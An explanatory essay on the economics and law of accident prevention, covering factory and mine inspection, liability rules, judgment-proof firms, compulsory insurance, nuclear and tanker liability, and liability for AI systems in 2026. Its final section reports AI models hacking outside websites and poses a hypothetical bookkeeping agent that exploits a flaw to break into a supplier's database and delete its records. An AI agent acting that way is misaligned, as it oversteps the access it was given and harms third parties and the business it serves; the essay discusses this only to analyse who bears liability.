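On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers. Many survivors reported that a stairway door had been locked, which broke the factory rules. Shortly before the fire, a state factory inspector had reported that the fire escape was inadequate. He sent the report to the city's buildings department because the factory inspectors believed that the courts had put fire escapes outside their authority.

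That department had known about the building since 1900, when it let the architects leave out a required staircase because they promised the fire escape would serve as a third way down to the ground. The builders ended it at the second floor. Officials explained after the fire that they had 47 inspectors for 50,000 buildings and heard about violations in old buildings only if someone complained. They also had to enforce their orders through the civil courts, where, they said, the owner usually won.

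New York then passed new fire rules and quadrupled its spending on labour matters, to more than $1 million by 1915. But the *New York Times* reported in 1916 that only 246 of the 3,711 factories violating the new stairway rules had complied, and that the state had begun just two prosecutions. New York was still spending less on inspection per factory worker than most coal states spent per miner.

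Mine inspectors had fewer places to visit, but many states did not employ enough of them to make the visits the law required. A governor of West Virginia said in 1919 that inspectors earned less than men who drove mules. Some left for jobs with coal companies at up to twice the pay. Inspectors could not impose fines themselves, so they needed a prosecutor to bring a case and a local court to convict.

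When prosecutors did bring cases, they mostly charged miners. In West Virginia in 1910, miners were the defendants in 159 of 163 cases. In Pennsylvania from 1908 to 1911, prosecutors brought 392 cases against mine workers, 70 against foremen and fire bosses (who checked for gas), and 27 against superintendents. Ohio collected $400 in fines under its new mining law in 1911, when the three states together had about 3,200 mines.

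Despite these weaknesses, mine inspection seems to have saved lives. Fishback and Aldrich both found fewer accidents where states spent more on inspection. Of the rules Fishback tested, only three had a measurable effect: more frequent visits by foremen, safer explosives, and a ban on riding on coal cars. All three at least partly controlled what miners did, which fits the explanation that miners took more risks than their employers could easily prevent. In factories, neither Chelius nor Buffum found that spending more on inspection significantly reduced deaths.

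A fixed rule could also become outdated as machines changed, so in 1911 Wisconsin gave an industrial commission the power to write and revise safety codes without a new act of the legislature. Eighteen states had such commissions by 1930, but only Wisconsin and six others made much use of the power.

### How employers influenced the rules

Large employers had the money and the votes to shape these laws. In coal, they mostly used their influence to keep regulation weak. Large operators dominated the committee that drafted Colorado's revised mining law in 1913. In West Virginia, operators persuaded the legislature to reject every new rule that the chief mine inspector had proposed after a series of explosions. In 1908, the state appointed a mine owner, John Laing, as chief mine inspector, and he later ran the operators' association in his county.

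Fishback compared 23 coal states between 1902 and 1930 to see whether this was a general pattern, allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected all of them. When the average mine in a state had 36 more workers, the state spent about 64 cents less per miner on inspection, in 1967 prices. Most states had spent less than $2 per miner in 1902. States with larger mines also had slightly fewer safety rules, but that result could easily be due to chance. Part of the difference in spending could be because inspecting one large mine may cost less per miner than inspecting several small ones. Political influence also likely explains some of it, given the accounts from Colorado and West Virginia.

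In manufacturing, by contrast, states with larger factories regulated earlier. For each additional worker in the average factory, a state was about 5 percent more likely to introduce factory inspectors in a given year.

Reformers may have imposed safety rules on large firms because they thought big, mechanised factories were more dangerous and distrusted the power of the companies that owned them. Alternatively, large firms may have wanted the rules because they would hurt smaller competitors. Suppose a new rule requires every factory to have a safety officer, who costs $2,000 a year. That is $100 per worker for a workshop with 20 workers, but only $2 per worker for a company with 1,000, or nothing extra if the company already employs a safety officer.

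Fishback thinks the second explanation fits factory inspection somewhat better, because states with stronger unions did not introduce inspectors any earlier. Some union leaders expected business to write the rules and preferred to bargain with employers directly. But unions were only one of the groups that wanted reform, and the measures of union strength are crude, so the evidence is inconclusive. Even if large firms supported the rules for selfish reasons, workers in small factories could have gained from them.

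The difference between mines and factories probably arose because coal owners could organise more easily than factory owners. Coal laws affected a single industry whose owners already had associations and, in remote districts, great influence over local courts. Factory laws covered many industries with different interests. Many factory laws also protected women and children, whom legislators were more willing to help, and coal mines did not employ women.

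### Small fines and large damages

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that regulation can work where liability fails, because regulatory penalties are smaller. A firm facing a large payment has good reason to spend money avoiding it, by bribing or intimidating officials or, more often, by hiring better lawyers and delaying the case. Glaeser and Shleifer call these tactics subversion.

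In the model, the penalty needed to make a firm take a precaution equals the precaution's cost divided by the chance that the firm is penalized for skipping it. An unguarded machine injures someone in only 2 percent of years, so a court has to impose a large penalty to make the $40 guard worth buying. Under strict liability the penalty must be even larger, because the guard lowers the owner's chance of paying by only 1.5 percentage points. An inspector can find a missing guard before an accident happens.

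| When the owner pays | Effect of the guard on the yearly chance of paying | Smallest penalty that makes the guard worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident, under negligence | Falls from 2 percent to zero | $2,000 |
| After an accident, under strict liability | Falls from 2 to 0.5 percent | $2,667 |
| After an inspection, if inspectors come every two years | Falls from 50 percent to zero | $80 |
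| After an inspection, if inspectors come every 13 years | Falls from 7.7 percent to zero | $520 |
| After an inspection, if inspectors come every 75 years | Falls from 1.3 percent to zero | $3,000 |

If an owner can escape any penalty by spending $1,000 on lawyers, he will do so after an accident, under either liability rule. That costs him an average of $20 a year, so he does not buy the guard. But he would not spend $1,000 to avoid a fine of $80 or $520, so inspections make him buy it.

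Glaeser and Shleifer use the model to explain why the United States turned to regulation around 1900. An incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturing firms with more than $100,000 in assets. By 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million. Larger firms could cause larger accidents, but they did not have to spend proportionately more to influence a judge. Even one worker's claim could matter a great deal to a railway or steel company, because losing it would set a precedent for similar claims.

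The argument depends on inspectors finding missing guards more often than missing guards injure people. The last two rows of the table use Kniesner and Leeth's inspection rates for the United States around 2000, which are once in 13 years for workers in hazardous jobs and once in 75 years for the typical worker. At the lower rate, a fine would have to be larger than the penalties needed under either liability rule. A fine too small to be worth fighting may also be too small to make a firm comply, as happened at Pymm.

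The history supports only part of the argument. Fishback searched the *New York Times* index for 1900 to 1910 and found seven cases of judges charged with bribery or corruption, only two of which were connected to workplaces. There is much better evidence that delay and legal costs kept injured workers from being paid. But coal operators also weakened regulation by influencing the laws, the budgets and the choice of inspectors, which cost them less than fighting every fine. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's work, argues that neither courts nor regulators are always the better choice, because firms can subvert both.

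### Inspections since the 1960s

Chelius studied 1967 injuries at 2,627 American factories with more than 100 workers each. Stricter state safety standards and enforcement made no difference to the injury rate at most of them, but reduced it at the largest tenth, which had at least 779 workers each. He suggests that inspectors paid more attention to large factories.

The 1970 act that created OSHA put most American workplaces under federal safety rules. Around 2000, the country had about 2,000 inspectors for 6 million workplaces, and Kniesner and Leeth concluded that OSHA had done little to improve safety. Most of the studies they reviewed had found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths. They also noted that Quebec's safety agency spent more than four times as much per worker on prevention, with no better results.

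Deaths at work fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970 and 8 in 1993. Kniesner and Leeth stress that the decline began long before OSHA, but by these figures it averaged about 1.9 percent a year before 1970 and 3.5 percent afterwards. The earlier decline does not show that OSHA failed, though the faster decline does not prove that it worked either, since people were also moving into safer jobs.

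National death rates are also a poor test of inspection. More than 40 percent of deaths at work in the 1990s came from transport accidents and about 17 percent from assaults and suicides, which a factory inspector can do little about. Comparing inspected workplaces with others can mislead too, since inspectors often visit because of a complaint or an accident, and the places they inspect may be unusually dangerous to begin with.

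Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, followed individual American mines from 2000 to 2014. After a death at a mine, fines there rose in the first year and federal inspections rose by 23 percent in the second. Accidents that caused no death or permanent disability fell by 14 percent, but more serious accidents did not change significantly. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The death itself may also have frightened managers and miners into taking more care, so the inspections may not account for all of the 14 percent fall.

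The study found larger changes after disasters, defined as accidents that killed at least five people. In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had 17 percent fewer minor accidents and 83 percent fewer deaths, although federal inspectors had not visited more often. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41 percent, and output per hour at the other mines fell by 11 percent. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that mine owners expected the public and the authorities to treat any further accident more harshly. The care model predicts this kind of response when accidents become more expensive. Only five mines in the data had disasters, so the 83 percent figure is uncertain.

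Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that the extra safety cost $4.76 in lost output per hour worked. They valued the reduction in accidents at $1.87 per hour, counting each life saved as worth $6.5 million. By that measure, the mines were taking more care than was worthwhile. The two figures would be roughly equal if a life were valued at about $18 million.

### Should compliance protect a firm from lawsuits?

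A firm that has obeyed every safety rule may think it unfair to pay damages as well. Under workers' compensation, it owes benefits to its own injured employees even if it has complied. Whether compliance should protect a firm from damages therefore matters mainly for claims by strangers and customers, and for claims against machine makers.

Factory inspection mattered more to employers before workers' compensation. In 1902 Washington's supreme court limited the assumption-of-risk defence. If a worker had reported a fault and his employer had told him to go back to work, the employer could no longer argue that the worker had accepted the danger. Employers feared losing the defence altogether and helped to pass the state's Factory Inspection Act of 1903. An employer who broke the act was negligent, but inspectors could certify a workplace as safe. Several lower courts let employers with certificates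 use the assumption-of-risk defence.

The supreme court overruled them, holding that a machine without safeguards was evidence of negligence even if the employer had a certificate. In 1905 employers persuaded the legislature to require only a "reasonable" safeguard instead of a "proper" one. This helped them only until the court reasoned that a machine that had caused an accident must have lacked the necessary safeguard, which came close to strict liability.

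Shavell's argument for using both methods also counts against a complete compliance defence. In the earlier example, the owner who ran his machine day and night bought the $50 interlock only because his victims could sue. If installing the required guard had protected him from lawsuits, he would not have bought the interlock. The defence would also make weak rules more valuable to employers. Colorado's coal operators would have had even more reason to influence the 1913 law if complying with it had freed them from liability.

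Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue for giving firms that comply with safety standards some protection from liability. Courts make mistakes, and a firm that expects to lose lawsuits even if it is careful may decide not to enter a market or develop a new product. If the product would have benefited other people as well as the firm, society loses more than the firm does. Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that regulators assess the risk in advance and set a standard. Compliance would then rule out liability in some situations and only reduce the damages in others.

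Suppose a new machine earns its owner $60 a year before safety costs and gives other people $30 of benefits they do not pay for. A guard costs $40 a year and leaves $25 of expected harm, so running the machine with the guard is worth $25 a year to society. If courts judge care accurately, a careful owner makes $20 a year under negligence. If they mistakenly find him negligent after every accident, he loses $5 a year and shuts the machine down, unless a compliance defence protects him from liability.

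Without the $30 of benefits to others, the machine would cost society $5 more than it earned, and the same defence would keep it running when it should stop. The defence is therefore easiest to justify for a new product with wide benefits whose risk the regulator understands well enough to set a good standard. It is hardest to justify where the regulated firms wrote the standard themselves or where hardly anyone checks that they follow it.

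## Harms larger than the firm can pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. For example, a hypothetical chemical company with $1 billion in assets runs a plant that has a 1 percent chance, over its working life, of an explosion that would do $10 billion of harm to the neighbours. A $50 million safeguard would remove the danger, and would be worth $100 million to society in expected harm prevented. But the company would be bankrupt after paying the first $1 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $10 million in expected damages, and the company would not buy it.

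Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adapted the care model to this case. A strictly liable firm whose assets, y, are less than the possible loss, L, minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)L. The smaller its assets, the less it spends on care. The chemical company would need more than $5 billion in assets for the safeguard to be worth its price to it.

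The company also has too little reason to close a plant that does more harm than good. Suppose the plant earns $40 million before safety costs and damages. The safeguard costs $50 million, and running the plant without it causes $100 million in expected harm, so society would be better off if the plant closed. But the company expects to pay only $10 million in damages, so it keeps the plant open without the safeguard and expects to make $30 million.

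Shavell found that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes due care is not liable under negligence. Suppose due care requires a safeguard that lowers the chance of an explosion from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, and the harm would exceed the company's assets. With $4 billion in assets, the company would reduce its expected liability by $40 million under strict liability and $60 million under negligence. If the safeguard costs between those amounts, the company would buy it only under negligence. With $1 billion in assets, it would save at most $15 million, so it would not buy the safeguard under either rule.

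Limited assets also remove the incentive to make a disaster smaller. A $1 million wall might reduce the harm from an explosion from $10 billion to $2 billion, but a company with $1 billion in assets would still lose everything it owned, so the wall would save it nothing. Tripling the damages would not help, because the company would still have only $1 billion to lose. Higher damages can change its behaviour only for accidents whose harm it can pay for.

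### Moving the hazard into a smaller company

A company with $20 billion could pay for the damage from the explosion, so it would buy the safeguard. But a parent company usually does not have to pay a subsidiary's debts. If the company moves the plant into a subsidiary with $200 million in assets, the safeguard saves the subsidiary only $2 million.

Hansmann and Kraakman report in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that tobacco and hazardous waste companies used subsidiaries in this way, while chemical companies tended to split up or shrink. Borrowing can have a similar effect. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid from those assets before accident victims, so financing a plant with such a loan leaves less for the victims.

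Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for a wider pattern in the small firms that entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. Hansmann and Kraakman summarise the result: the formation of small firms rose noticeably in hazardous industries, compared with the general trend. They conclude that a very large proportion of these firms wanted mainly to avoid liability. The evidence does not establish this, because a count of new firms does not show why their founders set them up. New safety and environmental rules in the same years could also have favoured small firms, if inspectors visited them less often.

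*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares pollution releases under different state liability laws. It found that strict liability had not necessarily increased the number of small firms, though small firms may have specialised in riskier processes. It also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases, but only in models that allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted the rule.

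A Supreme Court decision allows a more direct test of how limited liability affects safety spending. A 1980 federal law makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites. Some appeals courts had made parent companies pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent had the power to control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as the site's operator only if it had run the site itself. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents more protection with plants in regions where courts had already taken the narrower view of parent liability, including plants with the same parent.

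Over the next five years, the newly protected plants increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to equipment and production that would have reduced pollution, while output and employment hardly changed. The effects were concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, whose parents were the most likely to have had to pay under the old rule. This is good evidence that parents had been paying for precautions partly to protect their own money.

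Another study linked each extra layer of subsidiaries to 39 percent higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. That figure is harder to interpret because companies with dirtier plants have more reason to add layers.

### Compulsory insurance

The chemical company is unlikely to buy full insurance voluntarily. Even at a price equal to the expected loss, $10 billion of cover would cost $100 million, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm that its neighbours would otherwise bear. A law could require the company to buy the cover. If the insurer can see whether a plant has the safeguard, it can charge $100 million less for a plant that does, and the company will buy the safeguard.

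If the insurer cannot tell whether the company has taken a precaution, compulsory insurance can make the plant more dangerous. The premium is the same with or without the precaution, and the company's own $1 billion is no longer at risk. The company may then give up even a cheap precaution that it would have taken without insurance. In Shavell's example of an electric utility with a nuclear plant, the insurer can check equipment fairly easily but may not know how well the utility trains its operators.

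Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that partial cover can also weaken the incentive. A company with $5.02 billion would buy the $50 million safeguard, which would save it $50.2 million. Suppose the law makes the company buy $5 billion of cover for a flat premium of $50 million. An explosion would still bankrupt it, because it would owe another $5 billion and have only $4.97 billion left after paying the premium. The safeguard would then save it only $49.7 million, so the company would no longer buy it.

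In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers, who can contaminate groundwater and then go bankrupt, to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes a study by Judson Boomhower, which found that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often after the law took effect. The rate did not change among large drillers, who could already pay for most damage, so a general change in drilling or enforcement is less likely to have caused the improvement. Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry.

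The required cover can also be far too small. When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that operators could meet Texas's requirements with a bond of $2 per foot of depth, although plugging a well cost about $16 per foot in 2024. At those rates, an 8,000-foot well needs a $16,000 bond but costs $128,000 to plug, so an owner with no other assets saves money by abandoning the well. Cowan's (2026) *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up the state's abandoned wells at a record $202 million.

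### Minimum assets

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may run a dangerous plant. In the chemical example, a minimum a little above $5 billion would ensure that every eligible company buys the safeguard. Unlike insurance, an asset requirement leaves the company's own money at risk, so it can work better where insurers cannot observe how careful a company is.

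A minimum asset requirement also keeps out small firms that ought to be in the business. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude firms that could easily pay $100,000 and might have taken reasonable care. He shows that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because a firm with assets just below that amount has nearly the right incentives, and excluding it does more harm than good. Owners may also find ways to move assets out of a court's reach.

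### Making parents, lenders and shareholders pay

If the parent with $20 billion had to pay for its subsidiary's accidents, it would buy the safeguard, since it chooses the subsidiary's equipment and could not escape the damages. A bank that lends to the subsidiary may know much less about the plant. If the bank were liable, it would charge more interest to cover the risk, which would leave the subsidiary with less to lose, as a flat insurance premium does. Parents and lenders might also reduce their own assets to limit what a court could take.

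Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay any damages the company cannot, each in proportion to the shares they own. Shareholders can still go bankrupt, so this would raise the limit on what victims can recover but not remove it. LoPucki objects in *Against Limited Liability* that collecting from shareholders could take thousands of lawsuits, and proposes suing whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act.

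Defenders of limited liability reply that few companies have failed to compensate the people they injured, and that small shareholders have little influence over managers. The argument about small shareholders is strong, but it does not apply to a parent that owns the whole subsidiary. Companies have also failed to pay large federal environmental claims in full. Akey and Appel cite clean-up claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

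### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, electricity companies and reactor suppliers did not want to build nuclear plants without a limit on the damages they could owe. Congress set a limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and guaranteed money for victims up to that amount. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners bear all the liability to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, must give up most of their legal defences.

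Victims of a reactor accident are paid first from the site's liability insurance, which is the most that private insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds that coverage, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, whichever reactor had the accident. The amounts below are for 2025.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
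| Payments after the accident | 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same reactors, up to $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Owners can spread the shared payments over several years, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. The industry owes nothing above the limit, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

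No American accident has yet required payments from the shared layer. The worst accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, including legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

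Critics call the limit on nuclear plant owners' liability a subsidy, because owners do not pay for the risk of a larger accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. In the United States, the combined liability limit for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

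The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion above the limit for one reactor. If its yearly probability is one in a million, the uncovered expected loss is about $84,000 a year per reactor. If it is one in 10,000, the loss is $8.4 million a year, several times the $1.1 million that the average site with one reactor paid for private insurance in 2025. Too few severe accidents have happened to estimate these probabilities well.

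Supporters reply that the act gives victims a secure source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not. The argument is strong when the owner is small. Without the act, an owner with $1 billion in assets and the same $500 million policy could pay victims at most $1.5 billion, even if its legal liability were unlimited.

But sharing the loss weakens each owner's reason to prevent it. After an accident that did $10 billion of damage, private insurance would pay $500 million, and each of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million. If a $50 million safeguard at one plant removed a 1 percent chance of this accident, it would save a company that owned only that reactor about $1 million in expected shared payments. That is a tenth of what the bankrupt chemical company would have saved. The company would also lose its reactor in a severe accident, which is a much stronger reason to be careful than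 the shared payments.

Another argument for the pool is that it gives operators a reason to watch one another. In the example, the safeguard would save the owners of all 95 reactors a total of about $95 million, so they would gain from a joint rule requiring it. But a company with one reactor would save only $1 million by checking on its neighbour, and would benefit just as much if another company did the checking. Germany's accident associations dealt with the same problem through joint safety rules and inspectors. Once damage passes the limit, the pool gives the owners no reason to prevent further damage.

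Small reactors can fall outside the insurance pool. Those that generate less than 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of private insurance under current rules, and the federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million. One proposed plant would put six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water under one such policy. Together they would generate 462 megawatts, but their owner would not have to contribute to the insurance pool after an accident elsewhere.

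### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon could afford a very large clean-up, but many tankers belonged to companies that owned little besides the ship. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

The act made a ship's owner and operator strictly liable for clean-up costs and several kinds of damage, up to a limit. For a large tanker, the original limit was $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume) or $10 million, whichever was greater. The limit for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons was $120 million. The limit did not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill. States could also hold shipowners liable for more than the federal limit.

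Before their ships could use American ports, owners also had to prove, usually through an insurer or other guarantor, that they could pay damages up to the limit. This made it harder for the owner of a single old tanker to escape a claim by going bankrupt, though such an owner was still judgment-proof above the limit. Hansmann and Kraakman report that Shell announced plans to protect itself from spill claims by hiring independent contractors to carry its crude oil. If the contractors had fewer assets than Shell, the threat of damages would have given them less reason to buy safer ships.

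As well as imposing liability, the act required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones in stages up to 2015. In a double-hulled tanker, a space separates the outer hull from the cargo tanks, so a rock can tear the outer hull without releasing oil. In a worse accident, the second hull may only make the spill smaller. If it reduced the damage from $500 million to $200 million, an owner with a $120 million limit would owe $120 million either way. Without the mandate, many owners would therefore have had too little reason to buy double hulls.

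Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Double hulls cannot explain most of the early improvement, because much of the fleet still had single hulls. Owners' fear of larger claims may have contributed, but the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also made them plan for spills, and large tanker spills had been declining worldwide since the 1970s. Because the liability rules and the other requirements arrived together, the fall in spills is weak evidence for the effect of either.

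### Harm that appears decades later

An oil spill is visible within hours and its source is usually obvious, but asbestos dust caused diseases that appeared long after workers had breathed it. Johns-Manville, a large American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it. According to the Cato Institute, most of the important suits came from employees of other businesses who had handled the company's asbestos, for example while installing insulation. Johns-Manville's own employees generally had to claim workers' compensation instead.

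A long delay before damages are due reduces what a company will spend on prevention. Suppose a factory could install fans to remove dust for $200,000 and avoid $1 million in damages 30 years later. A company that could earn 7 percent a year on its money would need to set aside only about $131,000 today to pay those damages, so the fans would cost it more than they saved. Its managers may also expect to have retired by then. If the company has closed, the victims may have nobody to sue. Hansmann and Kraakman note that American states commonly let people pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years, and only for what the company had left to distribute.

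Victims may also be unable to prove who made them ill. Calhoun and Hiller (1988), in *Coping with Insidious Injuries*, point out that some long-delayed injuries are diseases that also have other causes, and that victims may be widely scattered. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, but so can smoking. Suppose 10 workers in every thousand would develop a disease anyway, and a company's dust raises the number to 15. The dust caused a third of the cases, but no victim can show that it was more likely than not to have caused his own. If courts require that proof, the company pays nothing. If the dust raised the number to 25, every victim could meet the test, and the company would pay for all 25 cases even though it caused only 15. Making the company pay each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that it was responsible would match its total payment to the harm it caused in both cases.

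The Cato Institute also stresses how much the law and medical knowledge changed between the exposures and the lawsuits. American courts did not widely adopt strict product liability until the 1960s. Decades earlier, a manager deciding whether to fit fans or print a warning could not have expected the claims that later bankrupted Johns-Manville, even if he knew asbestos dust was dangerous. When those claims came, they could make companies change their products and protect current workers, but they could not prevent exposures that had already happened.

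Calhoun and Hiller found that powerful companies such as Johns-Manville could postpone and sometimes escape liability, but might also be able to pay victims of diseases that appeared late. Johns-Manville reorganised in bankruptcy instead of closing. A small contractor that installed its insulation might have shut down years before the contractor's workers became ill.

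## Who is liable for harm by AI systems in 2026

When an AI system causes harm, courts mostly decide who pays under the negligence and product liability rules they use for other machines. AI agents are a harder case than a saw or a boiler. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, distinguishes agents by their ability to act autonomously in pursuit of an objective, so an agent may do damage that nobody asked for. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside companies and government websites.

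### An agent that deletes a supplier's records

Suppose a small building firm tells an AI bookkeeping agent to settle a disputed bill with its timber supplier. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a large developer's model. The supplier has given the building firm a login to the firm's own account. The agent finds a flaw in the supplier's system, gets into the main database and deletes four years of invoices, including the disputed one. Rebuilding the records costs the supplier $200,000.

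If a human bookkeeper had carelessly deleted the records, the building firm would be liable as the employer, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. But legally, an AI agent is not an employee and cannot be negligent. The supplier therefore has to find a person or company that was careless, or a product that was defective.

| Defendant | What the supplier has to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
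| Building firm (user) | It gave the agent too much access or ignored signs of trouble | It used the agent as the seller instructed |
| Software company (deployer) | It let the agent delete records without approval, or failed to monitor it | It relied on the developer's safety tests |
| Developer, for negligence | It released the model without reasonable testing or safeguards | Nobody could have foreseen this action |
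| Developer, for a defective product | The model is a product, and a safer design was feasible | Software is not a product, or the deployer changed it |

Suppose a monitor that blocks break-ins would cost the developer $3 million a year and prevent 20 incidents like this one, which together would cause $4 million of harm. Under the Hand test, a court that knew these figures should find the developer negligent for leaving the monitor out. But the supplier would need the developer's test results and records of past incidents to prove those figures.

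Another obstacle is that American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses in negligence and product liability cases. The supplier can avoid this rule if the erased records count as damaged property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. If the agent had altered a hospital's records and a patient had received the wrong drug, the rule would clearly not bar a claim for the patient's injury.

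The main federal hacking law may not help either, because it requires proof of intent. Legal experts doubt that anyone can prove intent when an agent acts on its own, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law". In the example, no one would be liable if all three companies had taken reasonable care and the model had no provable defect, so the supplier would bear the whole loss.

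### Blaming the machine

A company might also argue that the AI system, rather than the company, caused the harm. Air Canada tried a version of this argument after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

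California has barred this defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316 became law on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (California Legislature, *AB 316*). The law applies to all three companies in the example.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains the concern behind the bill, which is that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers do not foresee, and courts may then struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and home security as examples of systems that could make critical errors in unfamiliar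 situations.

The new law does not remove the difficulty the Assembly committee described. It stops a developer from escaping liability by arguing that the agent chose to break into the database, a prohibition that Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls "narrow but targeted". But the operative text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a bookkeeping agent to break into a database, which may have much the same effect on a jury.

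Each incident that developers disclose weakens the argument that similar harm was unforeseeable. A developer in 2023 might plausibly have been surprised that a model broke into another company's system. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer selling an agent with no protection against this would find it harder to claim surprise.

### The European directive

The European Union has gone further to protect people harmed by defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires all 27 member states to change their national laws by 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Covington (2025), manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault, and the directive extends this liability to AI and other software. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that substantially modifies the system after its release.

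A claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. But once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes these presumptions as new procedural mechanisms, and the manufacturer can try to rebut all of them.

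These rules help with the difficulty American claimants have in getting test results. A developer that kept poor records, or refused to hand them over, could lose a case it might otherwise have won, so developers also have a reason to document their tests.

The timber supplier could not use any of this, however defective the agent was, because the directive compensates only natural persons, not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the agent had erased a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them.

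Manufacturers also keep some defences, including one for defects that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A developer might use it for behaviour that no available test could detect. The developer usually cannot escape liability for a defect that appeared after release if its own software update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, caused the defect.

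Another defence applies if the manufacturer never put the product on the market. That leaves a gap in liability for models that do harm during a company's internal tests. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving agents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible for such harm.

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date clarified by a correction to the directive. An older model generally stays under the previous rules unless its developer substantially modifies it later. Developers update their models often, so many AI systems could come under the directive fairly soon.

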